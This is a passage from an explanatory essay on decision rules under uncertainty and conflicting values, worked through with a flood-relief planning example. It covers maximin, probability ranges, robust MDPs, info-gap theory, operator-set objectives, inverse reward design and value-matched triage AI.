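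Plan D showed the failure of minimax regret, but maximin can fail too. Suppose a charity with boats will treat 60 more patients whenever the bridge is weak, whatever the team does. The worst results become 60 for A, 60 for B and 80 for C. Maximin therefore switches from the detour to the split load, even though the charity's help doesn't change how many more patients one plan treats than another.

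Equal probabilities fail when somebody divides the same situation into more states. If the team lists "sound and dry" and "sound but under shallow water" as separate states with the same results, each of the three states gets a probability of one third. The averages become 66.7 for A, 56.7 for B and 61.7 for C, so the vehicle goes over the bridge, even though the river hasn't changed. Luce and Raiffa accept that people need not find the states equally likely under every description, but point out that this leaves "equally likely" without a clear meaning.

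The Hurwicz rule fails the coin-toss test. For example, two plans might each yield 1 in one of three states and 0 in the other two, with a different winning state for each. If the best result has a weight of 3/4, both plans score 3/4. A fair coin toss between them scores only 3/8, because it yields an average of at most 1/2 in any state, even though the toss will always end in one of the two plans. Hurwicz could reply that an optimist enjoys the prospect of a large gain, which the toss dilutes, but Luce and Raiffa find this reply weak.

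No other rule could pass all the tests, because the requirements conflict. Suppose plan P treats 100 patients if the bridge is sound and none if it is weak, while Q does the reverse. Under complete ignorance they are equally good. Now split the weak state according to whether the river is rising or falling, and write the results in the order sound, rising, falling:

- P yields (100, 0, 0) and Q yields (0, 100, 100). They are still equally good, since splitting a state changes nothing.
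- Add R, which yields (100, 100, 0). Q and R each treat 100 patients in two of the three states, so they are equally good.
- P must then be as good as R, although R treats 100 more patients if the river is rising and never does worse.

So raising the result from 0 to 100 in one state makes a plan neither better nor worse. If adding a constant to one state's results also leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, the same increase must make no difference in any other state, whatever the results elsewhere. Three such steps lead from treating nobody in any state to treating 100 patients in every state, so the two plans are equally good. This contradicts the requirement that a plan better in every state must win.

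In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) uses the part of the argument that ends with P and R to defend the rule of assigning equal probabilities to the states. Critics reject that rule because its results depend on how people divide the states. He replies that the same is true of every plausible rule that ranks plans consistently and always ranks R above P. Maximin avoids this dependence only because it ranks P and R as equally good.

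Luce and Raiffa mention repairing maximin by deleting plans like P before applying the rule. In pairwise comparisons, P then ties with Q and Q ties with R, but R beats P. The repaired rule can identify a best plan in each set of options, but no single ranking of the plans can produce all of these results.

The same kind of argument explains why Hurwicz looked only at extremes. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) reconstructs his result. If relabelling and splitting states change nothing, a plan that yields 100 in one state and 0 in two is as good as one that yields 100 in two and 0 in one. A plan that yields 100 in one state, 0 in another and something in between in the third is at least as good as the first plan and no better than the second, so it ties with both. Only the best and worst results therefore matter, and a plan that fails in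 one state of a hundred ranks equal to a plan that succeeds in only one. Hurwicz could defend this, because treating the number of states as evidence assumes that 99 states are likelier than one, and complete ignorance rules out that assumption.

The axioms used to justify maximin also do not always require it. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) considers a firm facing a recession or a boom, where every possible profit in the boom exceeds every possible profit in the recession. Maximin then ranks plans only by their profit in the recession, so it prefers a plan that earns 1 unit more in the recession even if it earns 10 units less in the boom. The paper shows that when the ranges of results never overlap, Milnor's axioms allow maximin but also allow a rule that ignores the recession.

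The dispatcher also cannot safely choose a plan by taking a majority vote among the rules. Luce and Raiffa construct an example with three acts in which a majority of three rules (maximin, equal probabilities and a cautious Hurwicz rule) ranks the first act above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first.

### From ignorance to a range

Complete ignorance is rare. The dispatcher may have one engineer who puts the chance that the bridge is sound at 0.5 and another who puts it at 0.95, and no reason to trust either more. Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, argued in 1961 that people treat such cases differently from known odds. In one example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red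 or yellow".

No probabilities fit both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more likely than black. Adding yellow to both bets shouldn't change this, yet the second choice implies that black is more likely. In both cases people picked the bet whose chance they know, which is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow".

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this caution an axiomatic form in 1989. Their decision-maker has a set of probabilities, $\mathcal P$, and judges each plan by its lowest expected utility over the set:

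$$\max_{\text{plan}}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_p[u(\text{plan})]$$

Maxmin expected utility ranks each plan by its lowest expected utility across a set of probability distributions. Gilboa and Schmeidler kept the independence axiom only for mixtures with a constant result, and added an axiom that mixing two equally good plans never produces a worse one. The rule becomes ordinary expected utility when the set contains a single distribution, and maximin when it contains every possible one.

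If utility is the number of patients and $p$ is the chance of a sound bridge, A averages $100p$, B $50+10p$ and C $25+55p$. All three do worst at the lowest $p$:

| Range for $p$ | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.95 | 50 | 55 | 52.5 | B |
| 0.7 to 0.95 | 70 | 57 | 63.5 | A |

The choice changes when the low end of the range passes 5/9. The optimistic engineer's estimate of 0.95 doesn't affect these three plans, though it would affect the helicopter plan, which does worst when the bridge is probably sound.

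Judging plans by expected regret takes the optimistic end of the probability range into account as well as the pessimistic end. For the range from 0.5 to 0.95, A is at most 5 patients behind the best plan for the true probability, while B can be 35.5 behind and C 17.75. A team that minimises its largest expected regret therefore crosses the bridge, while a team with the same evidence and range that maximises its lowest expected value takes the detour.

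A range of probabilities may also fail to narrow when evidence arrives. The obvious method is to update each probability in the range separately. Suppose an inspector who is right 80% of the time reports that the bridge is sound. The range from 0.5 to 0.95 becomes 0.8 to 0.99, and the bridge is now the best plan. But a range covering everything between 0 and 1 would stay that wide after any number of such reports, because some starting probability is always low enough to outweigh them. In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2013) attach weights to the probabilities, so that one that fits the evidence badly can count for less, and choose by weighted expected regret.

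### Planning against uncertain probabilities

In a long plan the same difficulty can arise at every step. A robust Markov decision process replaces each transition probability of an ordinary MDP with a set of possible ones, and the planner prepares for the worst:

$$J(s)=\min_a\ \max_{P\in\,\mathcal U(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\,\bigl[c(s,a,s')+J(s')\bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal U(s,a)$ is the set of distributions that the modeller considers possible for action $a$ in state $s$. If the office robot's attempts to change rooms succeed somewhere between 80% and 95% of the time, the worst case is 80%. The expected time is then $1/0.8 = 1.25$ minutes, compared with 1.11 minutes at the earlier figure of 90%.

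Garud Iyengar, and independently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed in 2005 that a planner can solve such models by working backwards, almost as in an ordinary MDP. The method assumes rectangularity, which means that an imaginary adversary may pick the worst distribution for each state and action independently of its other choices. This lets the planner deal with one step at a time.

Rectangularity can make a plan too cautious, because it discards what the team knows about how the uncertainties are connected. Suppose a road crosses two bridges. Engineers know that one has a 0.7 chance of being sound and the other 0.95, but not which is which. Either way, a vehicle gets through with probability 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. If 100 patients are treated when it gets through, the road leads to 66.5 treated on average, which is better than a detour that treats 55 for certain. A rectangular model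 also allows both bridges to have a 0.7 chance of being sound, though the engineers have ruled this out. In that worst case, the vehicle gets through with probability 0.49 and the average falls to 49, so the planner chooses the detour.

A looser version, s-rectangularity, makes the adversary make a single choice that covers all the actions available in a state. This matters when one event affects the actions in opposite ways, as the bridge's condition does for the bridge route A and the helicopter plan D. If the adversary can choose separately for each action, it can make the bridge weak for A and sound for D, and both yield nothing. If it must choose one condition for both, a coin toss between A and D averages 50 patients when the bridge is sound and 45 when it is weak. Optimal policies in s-rectangular models can therefore require randomisation.

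A modeller who dropped rectangularity altogether could describe the two-bridge case accurately, but Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proved in 2013 that finding the best policy is then NP-hard in general. No known method solves every problem of that class in reasonable time. The tail average is one compromise, since it limits the adversary over the whole run, but it raises the computational problems described earlier.

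Distributionally robust planning usually builds its set of distributions by estimating one from data and including every distribution within some distance of it. The plan then protects against all of them. Suppose the bridge held in 9 of 10 similar floods. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a lower limit of about 0.51 for its true chance of holding, at 95% confidence, so a cautious team takes the detour. If the bridge held in 18 of 20, the observed frequency is still 0.9, but the additional evidence raises the lower limit to about 0.63 and the team crosses.

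This ties the degree of caution to the data, which is an advantage over a range that somebody made up. But it assumes that past floods resemble the next one. It can also exaggerate the danger in a large rectangular model, because the planner protects against the unluckiest estimate at every state at once, and bad luck at every state is far less likely than bad luck at one.

### Searching for the conditions that break a plan

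In robust decision making, a method developed by Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, analysts put off estimating probabilities. They start with a few candidate plans and simulate each one in hundreds or thousands of scenarios, varying everything they are unsure of. They then look for the combinations of conditions in which a plan misses its target, revise the plan to handle them, and run the simulations again. RAND researchers have used the method with water agencies in the western United States, whose reservoirs and pipelines must work in a climate nobody can forecast precisely.

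For the relief team, the analysts might vary the bridge's condition, the depth of water on the detour and the number of patients waiting. If the target is 40 patients, C fails whenever the bridge is weak, and B might fail only where deep water also blocks the detour. The analysts could then propose a new plan in which a motorcyclist checks the detour before the loaded vehicle sets off. Maximin and minimax regret can only rank plans already in the table, so a process that leads people to invent better plans has an advantage over them.

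The analysts still have to rank the plans, often by regret or by the share of scenarios in which each plan meets its target. Ranking by share treats every scenario as equally likely. Running another thousand scenarios with deep water on the detour would therefore lower B's score without any new evidence about the road, which is the same problem as splitting states.

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong it could be before a plan fails. The team sets a requirement, $m$, for the average number of patients treated. With an estimate of 0.9, a plan's robustness is

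$$\hat h(\text{plan})=\max\Bigl\{h:\ \min_{|p-0.9|\le h}\mathbb E_p[\text{plan}]\ \ge m\Bigr\}$$

where $p$ stays between 0 and 1. If the team requires an average of 50 patients, A tolerates an error of 0.4 in the estimate and C about 0.45, while B passes whatever the probability. If it requires 58, A tolerates 0.32, C 0.30 and B only 0.10. The most robust plan changes from the detour to the bridge as the requirement rises past about 55.6. The team needn't say how wrong its estimate might be, but it does have to say what result would be good enough.

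Moshe Sniedovich, a specialist in operations research, argues that the theory's robustness model is a form of Wald's maximin and therefore nothing new. He also argues that the model is poorly suited to severe uncertainty, because it searches outward from an estimate that, by assumption, may be a wild guess. In the flood example, changing that estimate can change which plan passes. If A and D were the only plans and the team required 40 patients, only A would pass with an estimate of 0.9, and only D would pass with an estimate of 0.3.

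Ben-Haim and other defenders reply that maximin requires a known worst case and picks the plan that does best in it, whereas an info-gap analyst sets no outer limit on the error and looks for the plan that meets a requirement over the widest range. The two methods can lead to different plans from the same facts, as they do here when the team requires 58 patients. This practical difference doesn't refute Sniedovich's mathematical point that the formula above contains a worst case inside a maximisation and can be written as a maximin problem. His objection about the estimate is more damaging in practice, because a long distance from 0.9 is reassuring only if the team has some reason to think the truth lies near 0.9.

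### Can the team always name a probability?

Bayesians reject this literature's starting point, that a decision-maker can have no probabilities to work with. Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms acts as if she had a utility function and a probability for every event, even with no frequencies to go on. To find the dispatcher's probability that the bridge is sound, somebody could let her choose between winning a prize if it is sound and winning the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100. The number of red balls is varied until she is indifferent, and their share of the urn is then her probability. Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, doubts that a decision-maker is ever unable to assign at least vague probabilities.

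Luce and Raiffa report a theorem that gives this view some support. It says that a rule can choose only plans that are best for some fixed set of probabilities if it meets a list of their requirements, including that the choice stays the same when the same amount is added to every plan in one state, and that rejected plans don't affect the choice among the others. Plan C is best only at $p = 5/9$, where it ties with A and B. If a dispatcher's utility is the number of patients, no probability justifies strictly preferring C to both.

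*On rereading Savage* (2021) recalls the statistician Dennis Lindley's demand that non-Bayesians say which axiom they reject. Defenders of ranges reject Savage's sure-thing principle, the axiom that Ellsberg's bettors violate. It holds that a result two options share should not affect the choice between them. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that many people kept to choices that violate it after reading an argument for it, so carelessness doesn't fully explain those choices. Some defenders also reject completeness. The dispatcher may have no exact point of indifference between the bridge and the urn, and forcing her to name a number would give the planner a figure more precise than her evidence supports.

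Giving up the sure-thing principle can lead to the same kind of change of mind as ranking plans by their tail average. Suppose an Ellsberg bettor chooses "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" and then learns that the ball isn't yellow. Her bet is now a bet on black, and she would rather have red. Her choice matters only in this case, because both bets win if the ball is yellow.

The flood case also shows when the dispute has no practical effect. If the two engineers put the bridge's chance of being sound at 0.5 and 0.95, a Bayesian who trusts them equally averages their figures to 0.725 and crosses, while a follower of Gilboa and Schmeidler takes the detour. But if the pessimistic engineer raises her figure above 5/9, both cross. The planner can compute that threshold before anyone gives a probability, and the team then only needs to find out whether the bridge's chance of being sound is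 above or below it.

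## Whose values does the planner optimise?

So far the relief team has ranked its plans by the number of patients treated. The team also needs its vehicles for other villages, and some plans put the vehicles at risk. With two aims, every plan has two scores, and someone has to decide how much each aim matters.

### Turning several aims into one ranking

Suppose the team adds plan E, in which a lighter vehicle takes a smaller load over the bridge. It carries enough for 75 patients and has an even chance of getting across even if the bridge is weak. With the bridge's chance of being sound back at 0.9, the plans compare as follows:

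| Plan | Average patients | Chance of losing a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| A: bridge | 90 | 10% |
| B: detour | 59 | 0% |
| C: split load | 74.5 | 10% |
| E: light vehicle over the bridge | 71.25 | 5% |

Plan C sends one of its two vehicles over the bridge, so it runs the same risk as A and treats fewer patients on average. A therefore beats it, meaning that A does at least as well on every aim and better on at least one. No plan beats A, B or E in this way, and these three make up the Pareto set. The set depends on which aims the team lists. The clinic always receives something under plan C, so C would be in the set if the team made improving the worst possible result a third aim.

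The commonest way to choose within the set is a weighted sum. Let $k$ be the number of patients whose treatment the team would give up to save one vehicle:

$$\text{score}=\text{average patients}-k\times\text{chance of losing a vehicle}$$

Plan A scores $90-0.1k$, B scores 59 and E scores $71.25-0.05k$. As with the one vehicle the team could not replace, the bridge (A) beats the detour (B) only when $k$ is below 310. E beats A only when $k$ is above 375 and beats B only when $k$ is below 245, so no value of $k$ makes E the best plan. Yet a team could sensibly want E, because it halves the bridge route's risk and treats 12 more patients than the detour.

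On a graph of the two aims, E lies on the worse side of the straight line between A and B, so a weighted sum never picks it. This can be defended, because a fair coin toss between A and B averages 74.5 patients with only a 5% risk to the vehicle, which is better than E. A team that faces many floods can alternate between A and B and lose nothing by overlooking E, but a team that faces one flood and would not choose its route by coin toss has a reason to consider E.

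Other rules can select E. One is to maximise patients among the plans with at most a 5% chance of losing a vehicle. A strict priority order doesn't select E, because it selects A if patients come first and B if vehicles do. A looser order might keep every plan whose average is within 20 patients of the best and then pick the safest of those, which is again E. The 5% and the 20 are value judgements, as $k$ is, though people may find them easier to state.

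A planner can also show people the whole Pareto set and let them choose. They can then see how much of one aim they must give up to gain more of another before they commit to a weight. But the set can be very large. If a journey has ten legs, each with a faster and a safer option, there may be 1,024 combinations, none of which is both faster and safer than another.

### Operators who could change the objective

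Designers usually fix the weights before anyone uses the planner. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, describes an earlier experiment in which a planner of this kind frustrated about 35% of its users. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do".

In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), Clare, Cummings and colleagues reported what happened when operators could change the planner's objective during a mission. Thirty people, only one of whom had military experience, each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles: two search aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. Each operator had to find ten hidden targets, track them, and destroy the hostile ones when orders allowed it. The planner proposed schedules, which the operator could accept, reject or modify.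 Only the operator could identify a target or approve a missile launch.

Ten people worked with a fixed objective, which favoured assigning many high-priority tasks and getting vehicles to them quickly. The other twenty could choose among five aims: covering new ground, doing searches the operator had requested, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Ten of them could select only one aim at a time, and the other ten could select any combination.

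An aim had a weight of 1.0 in the planner's objective if the operator selected it and 0.05 if not. An unselected aim could therefore still decide between schedules that otherwise scored about the same. The exception was destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0 when unselected, so the planner did not schedule strikes unless the operator had selected that aim. With a weight of 0.05, the planner could have raised its score slightly by scheduling a strike for an armed aircraft that had no higher-scoring task. Clare and colleagues allowed no intermediate weights, because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

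Each operator completed two 20-minute missions. In one, the orders were always to track every target and destroy the hostile ones. In the other, the orders changed every five minutes. Operators first had to search for new targets without attacking any, then search two named areas, then concentrate on close tracking, and finally destroy all hostile targets.

Operators using the three interfaces did not differ significantly in area covered, targets found, time spent tracking or hostile targets destroyed. With ten people per interface, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Operators found 11% more targets when the orders changed, whichever interface they had. Clare and colleagues could not tell whether the new orders guided people better or simply reminded them of their goals.

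Operators who could combine aims did better on some tests of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on. They answered questions about the mission more accurately than the single-aim group (p = 0.013, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the interface had no effect). Clare and colleagues also call their advantage over the fixed-objective group significant, though its p-value of 0.057 is just above the usual limit of 0.05. When new intelligence showed whether an unknown target was hostile, both groups that could change the objective were better at relabelling the target than the fixed-objective group.

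The single-aim interface had one clear success: its users found the most targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the orders put searching first. But they changed the objective an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 for users who could combine aims. Three single-aim users also destroyed a hostile target while their orders forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. The planner's objective could not include this prohibition. Clare and colleagues could not say whether inexperience, poor training or the interface itself caused these mistakes.

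People who could combine aims gave the highest ratings to their own performance and confidence, though they were no more satisfied with the plans. One of them wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

An earlier study by Forest and colleagues seems to favour a fixed objective. As Clare recounts, six people had up to 15 minutes to schedule several unmanned aircraft before a mission. Some versions of the software had sliders for weighting five factors: the value of the targets, risk, the share of missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged people to maximise target value and minimise time. An interface that did not let people change the objective produced the best plans on those two factors.

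That doesn't show whether the people chose well or badly. In interviews afterwards, they said they had set their own tolerance for risk and considered other factors too. Anyone who gives up some target value to reduce risk will score worse on a test that doesn't measure risk. For example, a dispatcher who takes the detour treats 31 fewer patients on average than one who crosses the bridge, which would look like a mistake if only patients were counted. But if the commander who wrote the instructions had already weighed the risk, an operator who adds her own caution is replacing the commander's values with hers. Six people are also too few to establish much about the interfaces.

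### When the stated objective is incomplete or wrong

Operators often have no time to state everything they want. *Hybrid Goal Selection and Planning in a Goal Reasoning Agent* (Floyd, Roberts and Aha) describes a robot whose supervisor has stated only some of her preferences. She may have mentioned only what seemed relevant, said "drive slowly" when she meant under 40 km/h, or never thought about a factor. She might also be hiding her preferences from a robot she doesn't yet trust.

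The robot records whether each possible goal would help (+1), harm (−1) or not affect (0) each factor, and estimates the goal's utility with a weighted sum:

$$\text{utility}=C_1f_1p_1+\dots+C_nf_np_n$$

Here $f_i$ is the effect on factor $i$, $p_i$ is the weight the supervisor gave it, and $C_i$ is a constant. Suppose the robot comes to a damaged path, and a detour would take longer (−1) but be safer (+1). The supervisor has given time a weight of 0.5 but has not given safety a weight. If the constants are 1 and the program ignores missing weights, the detour's utility is −0.5 and the robot stays on the damaged path. If the program uses a default of 0.75 for missing weights, the utility is +0.25 and the robot considers the detour because of a safety weight chosen by the programmer, not the supervisor.

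Direct orders are hard goals, which any plan must achieve. Other goals are soft, and the planner includes them only if their utility exceeds the cost of the actions needed to achieve them. Floyd and colleagues report that this method outperformed several simpler ones in simulated missions. The supervisors were also simulated, with randomly generated preferences, so the tests don't show how well the method works when real people leave things out.

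A planner can also ask. Asking for every weight would take too long, so Craig Boutilier and other researchers developed methods in the 2000s that choose questions by minimax regret, applied here to unknown values instead of unknown facts. Suppose the relief team's planner knows only that $k$, the worth of a vehicle in patients, lies between 0 and 600. Each plan's largest regret depends on that range:

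| What the planner knows | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ is between 0 and 600 | 29 | 31 | 18.75 |
| $k$ is between 0 and 300 | 0 | 31 | 18.75 |
| $k$ is between 300 and 600 | 29 | 1 | 17.75 |

Without more information, the planner would recommend E, a plan that is not best for any value of $k$. It can instead ask the dispatcher whether she would rather save a vehicle or treat 300 more patients. If she chooses the patients, A is certainly the best plan. If she chooses the vehicle, B is within one patient of the best, and the planner can stop without learning the exact value of $k$. The basic method takes every answer as true, so a careless answer removes the dispatcher's real value from the range, and no later answer can restore it. Bayesian versions avoid this by treating values that conflict with an answer as less probable instead of ruling them out.

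Objectives can also be complete, precise and wrong. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which a planner treats the objective it receives as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer wrote it with certain situations in mind, and it presumably works well in those. If $\tilde w$ is the stated objective and $w$ a possible true one, Bayes' rule gives

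$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\propto P(\tilde w\mid w)\,P(w)$$

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write the objective $\tilde w$ if planning with it in the situations she had in mind gives results that score higher on her true objective $w$.

Suppose the dispatcher wrote "maximise patients treated" in the dry season, when she could not lose a vehicle on any road. On dry roads, that objective leads to the same plans whether she values a vehicle at 0 patients or 600, so her instruction is no evidence that she considers vehicles worthless. When the flood comes, a planner that takes her objective literally prefers the bridge by 31. A planner that considers every value from 0 to 600 equally likely uses the average, 300, and prefers the bridge by 60 to 59. One that prepares for the highest value takes the detour, by 59 to 30.

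Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the cautious version. In their simulations, a designer had written a robot's objective without thinking of lava, and the cautious planner mostly avoided it. The same caution can make a planner avoid anything new, even a harmless road. The method also can't recover an aim for which the model has no variable, so a planner whose model doesn't record vehicle losses can't account for them.

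### Matching one person's decisions

A program can infer a person's values from their choices instead of asking them for weights. The largest recent effort to do this is In the Moment, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) starts from the observation that two experienced leaders may decide differently in the same situation, with no single right answer to judge them by. The programme's main test case has been triage, which means deciding which casualties to treat first.

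*ALIGN* (2025) reports how a language model chose which of two injured people to treat first, a thief or the person who tried to stop him. The thief's injuries were worse. With no value profile set, the model treated the thief first. When its instructions asked for a high regard for moral desert, it treated the other person first, though the medical facts were the same.

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe a method that keeps the final choice out of the language model. The model scores each option on attributes such as care, fairness and loyalty, and an ordinary formula then picks the option whose scores are closest to the person's profile:

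$$a^*=\arg\min_a\lVert s(a)-t\rVert$$

Here $s(a)$ is the list of scores for option $a$ and $t$ is the profile. Anyone can inspect the scores, which are the same for every profile. Adams and colleagues compared the method with existing ones on two sets of test questions and found that it matched target profiles better.

This formula ranks options by how closely they match a person's profile, rather than by a weighted sum of their scores. If the profile is 0.5 on both care and fairness, an option that scores 0.5 on both ranks above one that scores 0.9 on both. Matching is reasonable for a trait such as how much a medic lets blame affect priority, where more isn't better. But it is a poor way to pursue an aim such as saving lives, because it can select a plan when another plan scores higher on every value.

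The programme's central hypothesis is that people will trust and delegate to a system that decides as they would, but the early evidence was mixed. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, measured two attributes: how strongly people favour saving the most lives, and how much they consider survivors' later quality of life. In a trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, a closer match between person and system did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. After the team redesigned the scenarios, a closer match predicted trust for saving the most lives but not for quality of life. The team then changed how it scored the attributes and reanalysed the same data, and the match predicted trust for both. Because the team developed the new scoring method after a weak result, the method needs a test on new people.

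*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports that among 64 military medical staff, a closer match between system and user went with higher trust. The correlation was only about 0.23, so the match accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in trust ratings. When staff had to choose between a matched system and an unmatched baseline, they picked the matched one 85% of the time, which was the target for the programme's second phase, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by one of the developers. A forced choice between two systems shows which one people prefer, but they might still want to keep the decision for themselves. British researchers ran similar trials with military medics in October 2025, but *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the March 2026 announcement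 by the UK defence laboratory Dstl, gave no results.

Trust is also a poor measure of whether the values are good. McVay and colleagues study, among other attributes, how strongly a medic favours casualties from her own unit. A program that copies this preference may well win her trust, while a casualty from another unit waits longer. Nobody has measured the values of the patients, who have the most at stake.

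Two people can also make the same choice for different reasons. One dispatcher may take the detour because she cannot spare the vehicle, and another because he doubts the engineer's estimate of 0.9. If a new inspection shows that the bridge is very likely sound, he will cross, but she may still take the detour. A program fitted only to their earlier choices cannot distinguish between them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes an experiment that separates agreement on decisions from agreement on reasons. It uses one adviser that shares a person's decision, one that shares the person's reasons, and one that shares both.

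### When team members disagree

Suppose the dispatcher thinks a vehicle is worth 100 patients, while the driver, who would be sitting in it, says 500. The three plans in the Pareto set then score as follows:

| Plan | Dispatcher | Driver | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| E | 66.25 | 46.25 | 56.25 |

Averaging narrowly favours the bridge. The economist John Harsanyi gave a strong justification for this approach in 1955. He proved that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if every member and the group as a whole satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the group is indifferent between two plans whenever all its members are. The theorem does not specify the weights. Floyd and colleagues suggest basing them on the team's organisation, with more weight for a leader and equal weights among peers. Here, giving the driver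 slightly more weight would change the plan.

Plan E is both people's second choice, but a weighted sum of their scores again ranks another plan higher. If the team instead chooses the plan with the smallest maximum loss to any member, it chooses E. Compared with each person's favourite plan, E scores 13.75 points lower for the dispatcher and 12.75 lower for the driver, whereas A scores 19 lower for the driver and B scores 21 lower for the dispatcher. Both methods assume that a point means the same to both people, which no measurement can fully establish.

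Averaging also rewards exaggeration. Suppose a third member values the vehicle at 250 patients. The average of the three values is 283, so the team takes the bridge. If the driver now claims that the vehicle is worth 900, the average rises to 417 and the team takes the detour. Using the middle value prevents this, because it stays at 250 however far above that her claim is. However, the middle value also ignores how strongly she feels when she is telling the truth.

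People can disagree about both facts and values. Suppose one member thinks the bridge is 95% likely to be sound and values the vehicle at 600 patients, while another thinks it is 60% likely and gives the vehicle no value. Both prefer the bridge to the detour, by 65 to 59.5 and by 60 to 56. But a planner that averages their probabilities and their values separately uses 77.5% and 300 patients, so it overrules their unanimous choice and picks the detour by 57.75 to 10. One remedy is to check first whether all members prefer the same plan, and to average only if they don't. Some philosophers and economists doubt that such agreement deserves much respect, since it rests on beliefs that cannot both be right. If the two members checked the bridge together and settled on a single probability, they might find that they disagree about the plan.

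No formula can decide whose values should count. *When Disagreement Matters*, which examines disputes over national-security AI such as the US military's Project Maven, argues that taking account of different values depends on who receives an objection and whether they have the power to act on it. It describes a pattern in which an organisation absorbs the dissent and carries on as before. The same could happen to the driver if her 500 went into the planner's average every time but never changed the route. She would need someone with authority over the weights to hear her case.

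## Can a plan be optimal outside a closed problem?

Every comparison of the relief team's plans so far has used a rule to pick from a short list that included the bridge and the detour. The list closed the problem by fixing which actions were possible and when to stop counting patients. In a real flood, the dispatcher isn't given such a list. She could also send the vehicle on to a second village, or have it collect fuel on the way back.

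The American philosopher John Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* (2006) that, because of this openness, optimality is "not even well-defined outside of toy problems", meaning small, isolated problems in which only a few actions and conditions matter. He has in mind machines such as a rover exploring an unknown planet. He accepts that probabilities and utilities should guide their decisions, and objects only to the search for the plan with the highest expected value.

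### From single actions to plans

Classical decision theory, as Pollock describes it, compares actions one at a time. But actions can interfere with each other. Suppose a delivery robot with a low battery must decide where to recharge and whether to do so before delivering a package. The best choice for each depends on the other. Recharging first might be best, but if the robot picks a cheap charging station across town, where other work will keep it busy all afternoon, it may do better to deliver first.

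Actions can also work together. Pollock imagines someone who has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Both loads fit at once, but the weight may damage the springs. He gives no figures, so suppose that delivering the gold is worth 100 and the silver 60, that each trip costs 10, and that overloading adds an expected 40 in repairs:

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Gold alone | 90 |
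| Silver alone | 50 |
| Both on one trip | 110 |
| Gold on one trip, silver on another | 140 |

Anyone who compares single trips picks the overloaded one. Making two separate trips is better, although neither is better than the overloaded trip on its own. The planner therefore has to compare plans, which are groups of actions. Pollock expected planning researchers to agree with him up to this point.

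### A better rival for every plan

A planner that compares plans must identify which ones are alternatives. Pollock considers a simple test in which two plans compete if carrying out both is worth less than carrying out one alone. For example, suppose an office robot has to take a copy of a document to either of two offices. A second delivery would take extra effort and gain nothing, so the two plans compete.

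This test doesn't sort plans into separate sets of alternatives. Someone planning a wedding may want one borrowed thing and one blue thing. A borrowed blue scarf competes with a borrowed necklace and with a blue ribbon, but the necklace and the ribbon don't compete with each other. The natural rule is therefore to adopt a plan only if none of its own competitors has a higher expected value.

Suppose that delivering to office 1 is worth 10, delivering to office 2 is worth 8, and recharging the battery, an unrelated errand, is worth 5. The plan "office 2, then recharge" is worth 13. It still competes with "office 1", because only one office needs the copy, and it is worth more, so the rule forbids the robot to adopt "office 1". The rule also forbids "office 2, then recharge", because "office 1, then recharge" is worth 15. If fetching the mail is worth 4, "office 2, recharge, fetch the mail"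 is worth 17 and beats "office 1, then recharge".

If the robot can always add another useful errand, there is a better plan than any it considers, so no plan is optimal. The rule "adopt the optimal plan" then can't be used to choose a plan, even though any of these plans is better than standing still.

Pollock argues against fixing this by banning plans that join unrelated errands, because the ban would also rule out the two-trip plan for the gold and silver, which is the right choice.

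### A plan for every situation

Nobody can add an errand to a plan that already covers everything the machine will ever do. Pollock calls such a plan universal. A policy for a Markov decision process whose states described the whole world would be one example. If every plan is universal, one of them could therefore be the best.

Pollock's objection here is that there are too many possible situations. A machine that distinguishes only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings can face $2^{300}$ situations, or about $10^{90}$. He compares this to an estimate of $10^{78}$ elementary particles in the universe. General rules such as "recharge whenever the battery is low" cover many situations at once, but he finds it preposterous that they could let a real machine find the best action for all of them.

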